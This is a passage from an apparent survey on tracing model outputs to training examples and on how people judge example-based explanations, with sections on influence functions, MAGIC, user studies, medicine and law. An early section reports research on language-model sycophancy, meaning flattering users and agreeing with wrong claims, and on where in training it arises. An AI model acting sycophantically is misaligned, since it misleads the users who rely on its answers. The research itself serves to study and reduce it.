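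If many different parts of the data can each produce the behaviour, removing one group won't help either. The twenty near-copies of the misread 6 posed the same problem on a smaller scale, but here the interchangeable examples need not look alike. Before running any attribution, a designer can check for this problem by fine-tuning the model on an unrelated part of the data, such as coding problems. If the behaviour still appears, the cause probably lies in an earlier stage of training.

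### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, tests the limits of this kind of tracing. Two studies from late 2026 question a common explanation, that preference training teaches models to agree because people prefer agreeable answers, but they point to different causes.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The three tests were for giving up correct answers under pressure, agreeing with a user's opinions, and flattering users who ask for advice. In all nine combinations of model and test, the score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was at least 92 percent of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

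This is good evidence about when sycophancy appears in these models, although some scores had little room to rise. SmolLM3 already agreed with users' opinions 91.8 percent of the time after SFT. OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose most, by 11.7 points, during the reinforcement learning that followed preference training.

To connect sycophancy to particular datasets, Yang and colleagues compared each model's activations for agreeing and disagreeing answers to find a direction for sycophancy, much as for the concept "evil". They then measured how strongly the training data activated that direction. In two of the three models, examples from SFT and preference training activated it about equally on average, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each model all came from SFT.

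Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these scores do not prove a cause. Counting examples may also understate the effect of preference training, in which a model learns from the difference between two responses. In all three models' data, the accepted responses scored higher on average than the rejected ones. Other language models that had been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so some of the sycophancy in that data could still come from human preferences.

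Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the preferences directly in three datasets of human choices. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, though ties were the most common result in all three. The gap was often largest where the user was right, and the researchers counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. But for invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, and −2.3 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. Preference data can therefore reward sycophancy in some places even if the average effect is small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these choices to see what the models would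 learn.

They tested what happens when a language model judge supplies the rewards. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. For each value, they trained Llama 3.2 3B once with a judge that rewarded the value and once with a judge that rewarded its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent when the judge rewarded the value and 36.9 percent when it rewarded the opposite, and it was higher with the value than with its opposite in all 20 cases. When they chose values at random, agreement was higher with the value in some cases and with its opposite in others.

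According to both studies, a general human preference for flattery is probably not the main cause. Their other findings conflict less than they seem to, because Yang and colleagues compared stages of training, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared sources of pressure and did not examine SFT data. Neither team removed the suspected examples and retrained, so neither gave designers a witness known to affect the model's output.

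Some sycophancy has no witness in the training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, without changing the models. Across 14 models, this raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A designer investigating a complaint about a flattering answer should therefore first ask the same question without the profile or earlier conversation. If the flattery disappears, changing what the model sees before the question may fix the problem faster than changing its training data.

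## Testing whether the witness is the real reason and whether it helps designers

The suspected sources of sycophancy have not been tested, and neither have many of the rankings in earlier sections. A designer who acts on such a ranking assumes that the witness affected the output and that seeing it leads to a better repair. Either assumption can be true without the other. A mislabelled neighbour is worth correcting even if it did not contribute to the error, and a witness that caused the error may not show the designer what to change.

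Models that predict from their witnesses, such as wrapper boxes, settle the first point by design. For other models, someone has to test it.

### Minimum requirements for a similarity measure

Hanawa and colleagues proposed three tests that any measure should pass. The first checks faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what produced the output. The measure ranks the training examples for a test input twice, once with the trained network and once with a network of the same design whose parameters are random. The two networks process the input differently, so the correlation between the rankings should be close to zero. If the rankings agree, they reflect the data rather than the model.

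The other two tests check whether a user would find the witness plausible. In the identical class test, the top-ranked example must have the class that the model predicted. For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly grouped the original classes into two new ones and trained a network on the new labels only. The witness for a correctly classified cat had to be another cat, even if frogs had the same new label.

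They ran the tests on six datasets of images, text and tables. The percentages are averages.

| Measure | Depends on the model | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | No | 62% | 64% |
| Distance, last hidden layer | Yes | 88% | 63% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Yes | 89% | 64% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | No | 87% | 74% |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | No | 58% | 28% |
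| Influence function | Yes | 37% | 31% |
| Relative influence | Yes | 78% | 66% |
| Dot product of gradients | Yes | 70% | 40% |
| Cosine of gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75% |

A ranking by raw inputs fails the first test automatically. The two hidden-layer measures marked "No" failed because, on some datasets, their rankings correlated above 0.7 with those from the random network. Influence functions did badly on the other tests because outliers dominate their rankings.

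Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of the gradients, but its near-perfect class score partly follows from how the measure is defined. For logistic regression, the measure is the product of two cosines, one between the inputs and one between the residuals. A residual is the list of predicted probabilities minus the label, written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If the model gives a test image probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse, the residual for the predicted label "cat" is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training cat with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has the residual (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and its cosine with the test residual is almost 1. A training dog with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 has the residual (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), and its cosine with the test residual is −0.79.

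Examples with the predicted label therefore have an advantage whatever they look like. A designer could get a perfect class score with any measure by searching only the predicted class. The subclass result is more informative because the residuals alone did no better than chance on the subclass test. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which reuses both tests, gives chance as 1/C for C equally common classes, or 10 percent for ten classes.

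Passing all three tests is only weak evidence that a witness is the real reason. Almost any number computed from the trained parameters would pass the first test, even an irrelevant one. A useful witness can also fail the class test. In the toxicity example from the wrapper boxes, the nearest neighbour had the right label but the vote gave a different one, so the neighbour would fail.

### Removing the witness and retraining

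A more direct test is to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain the model, and compare the change in its output with the change from removing random examples. If removing the top-ranked examples changes the output much more, they matter to it. If not, the ranking may be wrong, or similar examples left in the training set may have had the same effect, as with the twenty near-copies of the misread 6.

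Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, removed training examples one at a time and retrained networks of increasing size. They began with a tiny network that classifies iris flowers, for which they could compute the Hessian exactly. For the test flower with the highest loss, the rank correlation between influence scores and the effects of retraining was 0.97 if the network had trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 if it had not. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. Since the Hessian was exact, the errors came mainly from using a straight-line estimate for a curved loss.

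The tests on larger networks covered the 40 training examples with the highest scores. On handwritten digits, the correlation for the highest-loss test image was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet50, a much deeper one. On CIFAR-10, ResNet50 had a correlation of 0.36 for the highest-loss image and 0.09 for an image with a median loss. Designers mostly investigate errors, which tend to have a high loss, so the correlations for high-loss images are more relevant to them. Weight decay does not reliably raise the correlation. For ResNet18, a smaller network, the correlation for the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

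Checking only top-ranked examples also has a blind spot, because it can't reveal an influential example that the method ranked low.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. The retraining itself was unreliable here. When they trained the network for two more passes through the full data, with nothing removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing a single training image. They suggest removing groups of training images instead.

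Bae and colleagues replied, as described earlier, that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one retraining measures. The two teams disagree about how much the starting point matters. Basu and colleagues found similar correlations whether they continued training from the trained parameters or started from scratch. Bae and colleagues found that the starting point was one of the main sources of mismatch. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) still described the reason for the fragility as unclear.

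### The linear datamodelling score

Many researchers now test attribution methods on groups, using the linear datamodelling score. For one test input, the procedure is:

1. Remove a random share of the training examples, such as 1 percent.
2. Retrain the model and record its loss on the test input.
3. Predict that loss by adding up the influence scores of the removed examples.
4. Repeat with many random removals, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and true losses.

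The final score is the average over many test inputs. A score of 1 means the method always puts the removals in the right order, and 0 means its predictions are useless. Only the order of the predictions counts, not their size, so a method that predicts rises of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 still scores 1 if the true rises are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

The score tests the summed effect of many training examples rather than the effect of a single witness. On CIFAR-10, removing 1 percent of the data takes out 500 images, so a method could do well overall and still rank the wrong training image first for a particular test image. A designer who wants to blame a fault on one witness should also test the effect of removing that witness alone.

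### Nearly exact estimates

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) got far better scores by changing both what is predicted and how it is calculated. Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order. Ordinary retraining makes these random choices again, which changes the model in ways that no method can predict from the data, and this effect is mixed with the effect of removing data. *MAGIC* repeats the original choices, so the retrained model differs from the original only because of the removed data. This suits a designer who wants to explain one particular model.

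MAGIC gives every training example a weight of 1, then works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how the final test loss would change if each weight changed slightly. This derivative is called a metagradient.

The three-point example from earlier shows what it captures. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 and takes two steps of size 0.1, each using all three examples. The first step moves θ to 1.2 and the second to 1.68. The model therefore predicts 1.68 for the test input, whose correct answer is 1. Extra weight on (2, 5) lengthens the first step by 1 for each unit of weight, but the second step undoes 60 percent of this, leaving 0.4. It also lengthens the second step by 0.52:

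change in θ per unit of weight on (2, 5) = 0.4 + 0.52 = 0.92

For each (1, 1), the total is only 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02, so the metagradient clearly identifies (2, 5) as the example behind the overshoot. TracIn would still rank (2, 5) as the strongest proponent, because it measures the immediate effect of each push, while MAGIC measures the effect on the finished model.

Even an exact derivative can give a poor estimate of what happens when an example is removed. Here it implies that removing (2, 5) would lower θ to 1.68 − 0.92 = 0.76, but training without that point gives 0.36. The estimate is off because the derivative describes the effect of a small change in an example's weight, and removing one of three examples is a large change.

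When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 percent of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's datamodelling score was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also correctly predicted the size of the resulting changes. Its accuracy declined as the share of removed data grew towards 20 percent, but one example is a tiny share of a real dataset.

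The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, which estimate the average behavior of retrained models rather than the outcome of one fixed run. But the gap is large enough to show that much of the earlier fragility came from the approximations. A deep network's dependence on its data can be quite predictable when nothing else changes.

MAGIC has three practical limits:

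- Each test input needs its own backward pass, which costs three to five times as much as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image this took about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But their cost hardly grows with more test inputs, and MAGIC's grows in proportion.
- Small changes in the weights must have smooth effects on the result, and many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. One workaround is to treat the first few hundred steps as a fixed starting point, but then MAGIC can't trace anything to the data in those steps.
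- Both language-model tests covered fine-tuning, so they don't show that MAGIC could trace an output to pre-training text.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed when designers have many errors to explain. One backward pass can compute either the scores for one test input or a weighted sum of the scores for many. Their two methods, MAGE and SPELL, choose a small number of informative sums and estimate all the individual scores from them. MAGE is designed to recover the scores themselves, so test inputs with large scores count for more. SPELL is designed to achieve a high datamodelling score and weights every test input equally. On CIFAR-10 and a 92-million-parameter language model, each did better at its own goal than existing alternatives.

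*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced the underlying algorithm and used metagradients to select training data for models with up to 2 billion parameters. *GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC to imitation learning, in which a system learns to act from recorded demonstrations. It estimates how changing each recording's weight would affect performance in the target setting, and uses these estimates to guide new data collection.

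### Finding a fault that nobody has pointed out

A faithful ranking may still not help a designer who doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the picture.

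To test such cases, they planted one of three signals in a single class of training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays, and dog photographs. They then added the signal to test images that the model had assigned to other classes. If the model reassigned more than 85 percent of these images to the class with the planted signal, they counted it as relying on the signal. A normal model had to stay below 10 percent for every signal and class.

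The tests covered heat maps, rankings of training examples by influence, and TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept for which the user supplies examples. When the test image contained the signal, the faulty model's influence rankings included more training images with the signal. This could help a designer who already suspected that signal. When the test image lacked the signal, the rankings of the faulty and normal models were statistically indistinguishable.

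The second result is weaker than it sounds. Adebayo and colleagues compared rankings using a version of the identical class test, which measures the share of top-ranked examples that have the test image's true class. This share would stay the same even if all those examples carried a hospital tag. In the experiment by Bacha and George described earlier, test images of sheep without a red square did retrieve training pictures with one, but the researchers already knew about the square. Adebayo and colleagues also warn that the class measure can inspire false confidence. All the tagged images have the same label, so a model that matches them by their tags will produce witnesses that agree with its prediction.

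Their study of 200 people is better evidence, since the participants could look at the images. The participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had heard beforehand about possible misleading signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
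|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who saw influence rankings rated the faulty model lower than people who saw no explanation, but they rated the normal model just as low. The rankings seem to have made them more cautious without helping them distinguish the two models. Only participants who had been warned and were shown TCAV explanations clearly rejected the faulty model, and TCAV requires the user to name the suspected concept in advance.

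The influence scores came from a simpler linear model trained to imitate the network, so a better estimator might have found more revealing witnesses. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown signals after all.

### How developers search for faults

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues built an interface with many kinds of explanation and asked 18 machine-learning practitioners to look for faults in a model that identifies bird species. Two-thirds succeeded. Others misread the explanations and settled on the wrong fault, partly because they favoured evidence for what they already believed.

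In interviews held before the interface was built, practitioners described a process that a single pair of images only partly supports. They typically formed a hypothesis from one image, such as that the model recognises a Gila woodpecker by the cactus it is standing on, and then checked it against more images. They also compared correct and incorrect outputs, and browsed the data to judge whether it was varied enough. The participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues had less opportunity to test a hypothesis this way, which may be one reason they did worse.

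Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, asked what people would want from training data attribution tools. They interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care and autonomous vehicles, and then surveyed 31 model developers. The interviews suggested that developers need these tools more than the people who use the models do. Developers wanted reliable, stable explanations that they could adapt to their own hunches while debugging. They generally preferred groups of training examples to single ones.

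These preferences fit the evidence on retraining, where the effect of one example often can't be distinguished from noise. Nguyen and colleagues criticise the field for working so hard to estimate that effect faster without asking whether anyone needs to know it. The demand for stability is also a problem for MAGIC, whose scores are exact only for one training run. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging over several runs to predict what a new model would do, but this multiplies the computation needed.

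Both groups were small, and Nguyen and colleagues recruited interviewees from their own contacts. People may also be wrong about what would help them.

### Measuring the value of a witness

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging an explanation by the decisions people make with it. Their framework describes a decision by the unknown state of the world, the available actions, and a utility that scores each action in each state. For debugging, the state is the set of correct labels for new test inputs, the action is the repaired model that the developer delivers, and the utility is that model's accuracy on the new inputs. The value of a witness is then

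value = average accuracy of models repaired with the witness − average accuracy of models repaired without it

Suppose a faulty model classifies 800 of 1,000 new inputs correctly. Designers who work without a witness raise this to 870 on average, and designers who see one raise it to 890. The witness therefore adds 20 correct classifications, or 2 percentage points, to the 7 points that designers gain without it. If some errors matter more than others, the utility can give them more weight.

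Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation computed from information it already has. A witness can still help a real designer, who can't look through 50,000 training images and may not think to look at the right one. They also recommend checking how much people could improve on what they achieve unaided. If every designer would find a fault alone, testing with that fault can't reveal whether witnesses help.

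The framework has been applied to an older experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Showing two similar training reviews raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, and highlighting the important words raised it by 10. But highlighting random words raised it by 7. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having anything extra to look at, perhaps because it makes people read more carefully. A fair test of witnesses needs one group of designers who see randomly chosen training examples and another who see none.

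Most of the available studies measure a proxy for this value.

| Study | What the researchers measured | What separates it from the value of a witness |
|---|---|---|
| Hanawa and colleagues | Whether witnesses depend on the model and share its predicted class | No repair |
| Basu and colleagues, Ilyas and Engstrom | How well scores predict the effect of retraining | No designer choosing a repair |
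| Adebayo and colleagues | Willingness to recommend a model | No repair |
| Balayn and colleagues | Success in finding a fault | No repair, and no group without explanations |
| Nguyen and colleagues | What developers say they want | No task |
| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | Success in naming a planted word | No repair |
| *FastIF* | Accuracy after further training on influential examples | An automatic procedure made the repair |
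| Teso and colleagues | Accuracy after corrections to pairs of labels | Random label errors only |

The last two come closest, because they measured the repaired model against a sensible alternative, either training on the known errors directly or choosing the witness by similarity. Both experiments showed gains from choosing the right training examples, but neither included the designer's work of looking at a pair, deciding what is wrong and choosing among several possible repairs.

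Liang and colleagues included a person's judgement, but only that of one birdwatcher, who compared species rather than a test input and its witness, and the researchers repaired the model themselves. None of these experiments randomly assigned designers to work with or without a witness and then compared the models they repaired.

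## Where people and institutions accept a past example as an explanation

A customer, doctor or judge usually cannot test a witness as a designer can, so they have to decide whether to accept it as it stands. Accepting it can mean liking the explanation, then relying on the output to the right degree, or admitting the example as a justification for a decision. An explanation that people like can still mislead them or be refused by a court.

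*Show me the evidence* (2026) separates trust, a person's willingness to rely on a system, from overreliance, the behaviour of accepting its incorrect output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. The doctor may trust the system too much, but may also have made a mistake or want to avoid responsibility for the decision.

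Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without a witness, users accept 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. With a witness, they accept 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. They now rely on the system more and would probably say they trust it more. Researchers who asked only about trust would therefore count the witness as a success, even though users reach the correct answer 80 times either way.

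### What users prefer

On the online platform QuickDraw, people draw an object and a neural network tries to guess what it is. Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested explanations on 1,150 of its users. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, users who were shown training drawings of the object they had meant to draw felt that they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Training drawings of other objects (cross-class witnesses) did not always improve people's opinion of the network. Jongejan and Holbrook suggest that these drawings sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people. A designer wants to see those limitations, so the display that users like less may be better for finding faults.

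Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, compared similar training examples with five methods that highlight parts of the input. They collected 4,970 responses from 455 people, who saw a test input, the model's prediction and two explanations each time and chose the better explanation. When training examples were an option, people chose them 89.6 percent of the time for photographs, 84.8 percent for heartbeat recordings and 70.9 percent for spoken words. For tweets, people chose LIME 70.4 percent of the time. LIME highlights the words that made the model classify a tweet as positive or negative.

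The result for heartbeats is hard to interpret. Jeyakumar and colleagues assumed that few participants could read a heartbeat recording, so they included the true label in the attention-check questions. People may like comparing two similar traces even if they cannot tell whether the similarity matters medically. The researchers also had to adapt some of the competing methods, which were made for photographs, to sound and heartbeats. Nobody measured whether any of the explanations helped people notice a wrong prediction.

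The kind of explanation a person prefers may also depend on what they want to do. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) asked 32 laypeople to choose and sort cards showing twelve forms of explanation, including similar, typical and counterfactual examples, for four tasks from health, safety, finance and education. They note that even one task can involve several goals. Someone selling a house may want to know how to raise its predicted price, while an estate agent may want to know why the prediction differs from her own. A similar house that sold recently could help the agent, but the seller needs to know what to change.

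### Judgments of fairness

Examples do worse as explanations when the output is a decision about a person. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on whether people consider automated decisions just. The experiments used invented scenarios about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, all of which ended badly for the person concerned. In the insurance scenario, the case-based explanation described Claire, an earlier customer with a similar driving record who had an accident the following year. The other explanations listed the influence of each input, the changes that would have altered the outcome, or statistics for relevant groups.

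Dodge quotes their main result about examples, which is that people found the decision less appropriate and the process less fair with a case-based explanation than with one that listed the changes. For loans, they also thought the applicant deserved the outcome less. Case-based explanations sometimes also did worse than the other two styles. But these differences appeared mainly when the same people saw several styles. When each person saw only one, differences between the scenarios hid any effect of the style. A real applicant normally gets one explanation, so the experiments do not show that a case would offend that applicant more than a list of reasons.

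Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, automatically generated the same four styles of explanation for a working model that predicted whether defendants in a Florida county would reoffend. The model used features such as age, race and earlier convictions, and was right about 67 percent of the time. The researchers showed each of 160 online workers six defendants' cases, all explained in one style. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the software had made its prediction fairly.

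They rated case-based explanations as less fair than lists of influences or group statistics, but the evidence is weak. If the style of explanation made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps this large about 6 and 8 percent of the time. The researchers also found these gaps only after adjusting for people's existing views on machine learning and on using race as a feature. Dodge later overstated the result by calling case-based explanation "the worst of the bunch" in this study.

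Part of the problem was the content of the explanations. In some test cases, the identical people contradicted the prediction. Dodge and colleagues also found that 24 percent of cases had only weak support, with between 45 and 55 percent of the identical people sharing the predicted label. Several participants complained that the numbers were too small or the percentages too low to justify a decision.

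Weak support for a prediction is useful to someone looking for faults. The test set included defendants for whom changing the recorded race would have changed the prediction. These predictions were all close to the decision boundary, so the matching people tended to split almost evenly. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than the others. The difference seemed larger with case-based explanations than with lists of influences, which looked the same for every defendant, but this result too was only marginally significant. An explanation can therefore get a low fairness rating because it reveals an unfair output.

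### Dodge's case against examples

Dodge argues from these studies that users dislike case-based explanations. He also cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which examples persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong, and did not improve their performance. This effect on reliance matters more than whether users like the explanations. But rule-based explanations misled people in the same way, although they slightly improved understanding of the system. *Comparables XAI* cites a more favourable study, in which examples helped people work with an AI system more than attribute-based explanations did.

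*Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023) also found that people responded well to examples. Its 89 participants saw predictions of whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Each prediction came with the most similar past drinker, shown alone, with a table or text describing the similarities, or beside the most similar drinker on the other side of the limit. Participants rated none of the four displays negatively. Adding the drinker from the other side lowered ratings for quality, convincingness and trust by roughly 0.25 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

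This answers Dodge only in part. The system did predict from the most similar case, and he accepts such explanations as sound when a system works that way. Gates and colleagues also did not compare cases with other kinds of explanation, and 90 percent of their participants had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They do describe an older experiment by Cunningham and colleagues that made this comparison for the same task, where people found cases far more convincing than rules.

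Convincing people is of doubtful value when the prediction is wrong. About half of the predictions in the newer study were wrong, and participants weren't told which. Whether a prediction was wrong affected their ratings, and Gates and colleagues think that errors probably lowered them, though they could not be certain. They also report that Doyle and colleagues found little overall benefit from counterexamples, but did find them useful when people already considered a recommendation incorrect, as a designer investigating an error does.

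Dodge also argues that moving a given distance may change the output close to the decision boundary but never does far from it. The problem gets worse when the data lack relevant features. Suppose an insurer compares a new driver with two earlier customers, Ann and Ben. On a common scale, Ann differs from the new driver by 1 in mileage and 5 in alcohol consumption, while Ben differs by 2 in each. With both features, Ben is nearer, at a distance of 2.8 compared with 5.1 for Ann. If the insurer records only mileage, Ann is nearer, at 1 compared with 2 for Ben.

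Weighting the features, as twin systems do, cannot recover a feature that nobody recorded. But if two people have identical records and different outcomes, a designer can take that as a sign that the data may lack something important.

Dodge also argues that one example is too little evidence that a system is fit for its purpose. A classifier that is right 99.9 percent of the time still gets some inputs wrong, so a single case proves little for or against it. At best, he argues, a similar case describes the context of a decision without justifying it. He compares this kind of explanation to Willie Sutton's reply when asked why he robbed banks, "That's where the money is." The reply is true but doesn't justify robbing them.

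How much this matters depends on the standard of proof. Dodge borrows a legal scale that runs from speculation through reasonable suspicion to absolute certainty. A designer comparing a pair of examples needs only reasonable suspicion to inspect a label, and can retrain the model to look for stronger evidence. A bank that refuses a loan has to meet a higher standard.

### Comparable sales

Property appraisers have long justified valuations by citing comparable sales. *Comparables XAI* notes that similar practices exist in estimating energy use and assessing health technology.

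The practice suits house prices because a house's market value depends on what buyers would pay for it. What they paid for similar houses is direct evidence of that value, even if no sale caused another. An owner who disagrees with a valuation also knows how to contest it, by offering a better comparable sale, questioning an adjustment, or pointing out that one of the sales was a cheap transfer between relatives.

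An AI explanation that copies the appraisal format does not automatically justify a price the way an appraisal does. Appraisers normally take their adjustment rates from market data or professional knowledge. *Comparables XAI* derives them only from the model, so they describe how the model values a house rather than how buyers do. If the model overvalues living space, a faithful explanation will overvalue it too. A designer needs to see this error, but the explanation gives an owner no reason to accept the price.

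### Similar images in medicine

Doctors who diagnose skin lesions can compare a new lesion with photographs of earlier ones. An early retrieval system called FIDE displayed the most similar images, each marked with a red or green dot to show its biopsy result. *Automated Dermoscopy Image Analysis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (2010) described it as the first successful retrieval system for such images, but its effect on clinical practice was still unknown.

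*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) tested a newer system at the University Hospital Zurich. Nine doctors, one expert and eight residents, each diagnosed 100 photographs without help. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same photographs again, rotated by 180 degrees. This time they also saw the six most similar images from a collection, each with its correct diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 62 to 84 percent, and confidence rose by 24 percent. The doctors mistook 53 percent fewer non-melanoma lesions for melanoma.

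The gain is large, but the trial had no group that diagnosed the photographs a second time without the similar images, so part of the improvement may come from taking a second look. The doctors may also have followed the labels without comparing the pictures closely. The label of the nearest image was correct 84 percent of the time, averaged over the seven kinds of lesion. For common moles, which make up two-thirds of the collection, it was correct 95 percent of the time. A doctor who always copied that label would probably have done at least as well as the doctors in the trial.

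The doctors did not see a prediction from the model, so the retrieved images were evidence about the lesion and did not explain an output. This may be a good way to use them. *Show me the evidence* describes two main approaches to reducing overreliance: getting people to consider the evidence for themselves, and helping them understand how reliable the system is. Showing labelled images without a prediction takes the first approach, although six images with the same label may amount to a prediction anyway.

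Probabilities can help doctors too. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with and without seeing the probabilities that the model PanDerm gave to seven diagnoses. With the probabilities, their accuracy rose from 69 to 80 percent, and the least skilled clinicians gained the most. The model alone reached 81 percent. The two trials used different doctors and test images, so their results do not show whether images or probabilities help more. Gassner and colleagues mention an earlier study in which users of image retrieval tended to prefer probabilities in the long run. They also cite a pilot study in which doctors found retrieval easy to use and engaging but did not yet trust it enough for routine work. Gassner and colleagues suspect that doctors wanted to know why the system rated two images as similar.

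Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, raise other concerns. *Pathologists' first opinions on barriers and facilitators of computational pathology adoption* (2023) reports 16 interviews about image-analysis software in general. A critical attitude to using the software with patients came up in nine interviews, and liability for its output came up in seven. Finding a similar past slide would not settle who is responsible if the diagnosis is wrong.

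Comparing a slide with past examples may be close to how experienced pathologists work. One of the 25 people interviewed for *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted in pathology?* said that senior colleagues can look at a slide and recognise the sort of picture it is, while juniors go through the layers and cell types one by one. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that experts' judgments become more automatic with practice and therefore harder to put into words. A similar slide could show what such an expert has in mind. A junior pathologist might also need a list of features, because two slides can look alike for reasons unrelated to the disease.

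In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians from two epilepsy departments to diagnose ten patients who had briefly lost consciousness and explain each diagnosis. The physicians most often explained a diagnosis by saying that the case was typical of the condition. They then rated explanations that a computer had assembled from the patients' symptoms and other features. They found these fairly easy to understand, but most would not have used them to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the explanations and predictions were.

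The study did not test explanations that cite past patients, so it does not show whether these physicians would welcome a witness. Unlike a typical case, which condenses what a doctor has learned from many patients, a witness is one patient, who may be unusual or have the wrong diagnosis on record.

### Following a precedent

Lawyers in common-law systems also argue from past cases, but a precedent has an authority that a training example lacks. A court must normally follow a decision by a higher court in the same system, even if its judges think that decision is wrong. By contrast, a designer who thinks a witness has the wrong label should correct the label.

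The reasoning behind the earlier decision also matters more than how closely the facts match. Suppose a higher court has held an innkeeper responsible for money stolen from a guest's room, because guests have to trust the innkeeper. It has also held that a railway was not responsible for money stolen from a passenger's open seat. A thief then takes money from a passenger's locked cabin on an overnight ship. A search over recorded features might return the railway case, since ships and trains both sell tickets and carry passengers. A judge could still follow the inn case, because a passenger asleep in a private cabin has to trust the shipowner in the same way.

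A training example comes with a label but no reasoning, so nobody can check whether the reason for the label applies to the new input. In many datasets, the label records an outcome rather than a decision. The labels in the recidivism data, for example, show whether earlier defendants reoffended, not whether a judge ruled that later defendants with the same age and number of convictions should get the same treatment.

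A lawyer who wants to avoid a precedent distinguishes it by naming a relevant difference between the cases. This resembles the teacher's correction in discriminative feature feedback, except that the teacher may name any feature that separates the examples, while the lawyer's difference must be legally relevant. A court should reject race as a reason for treating two defendants differently, even if it separates them perfectly in the data.

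### Judging a person by what others did

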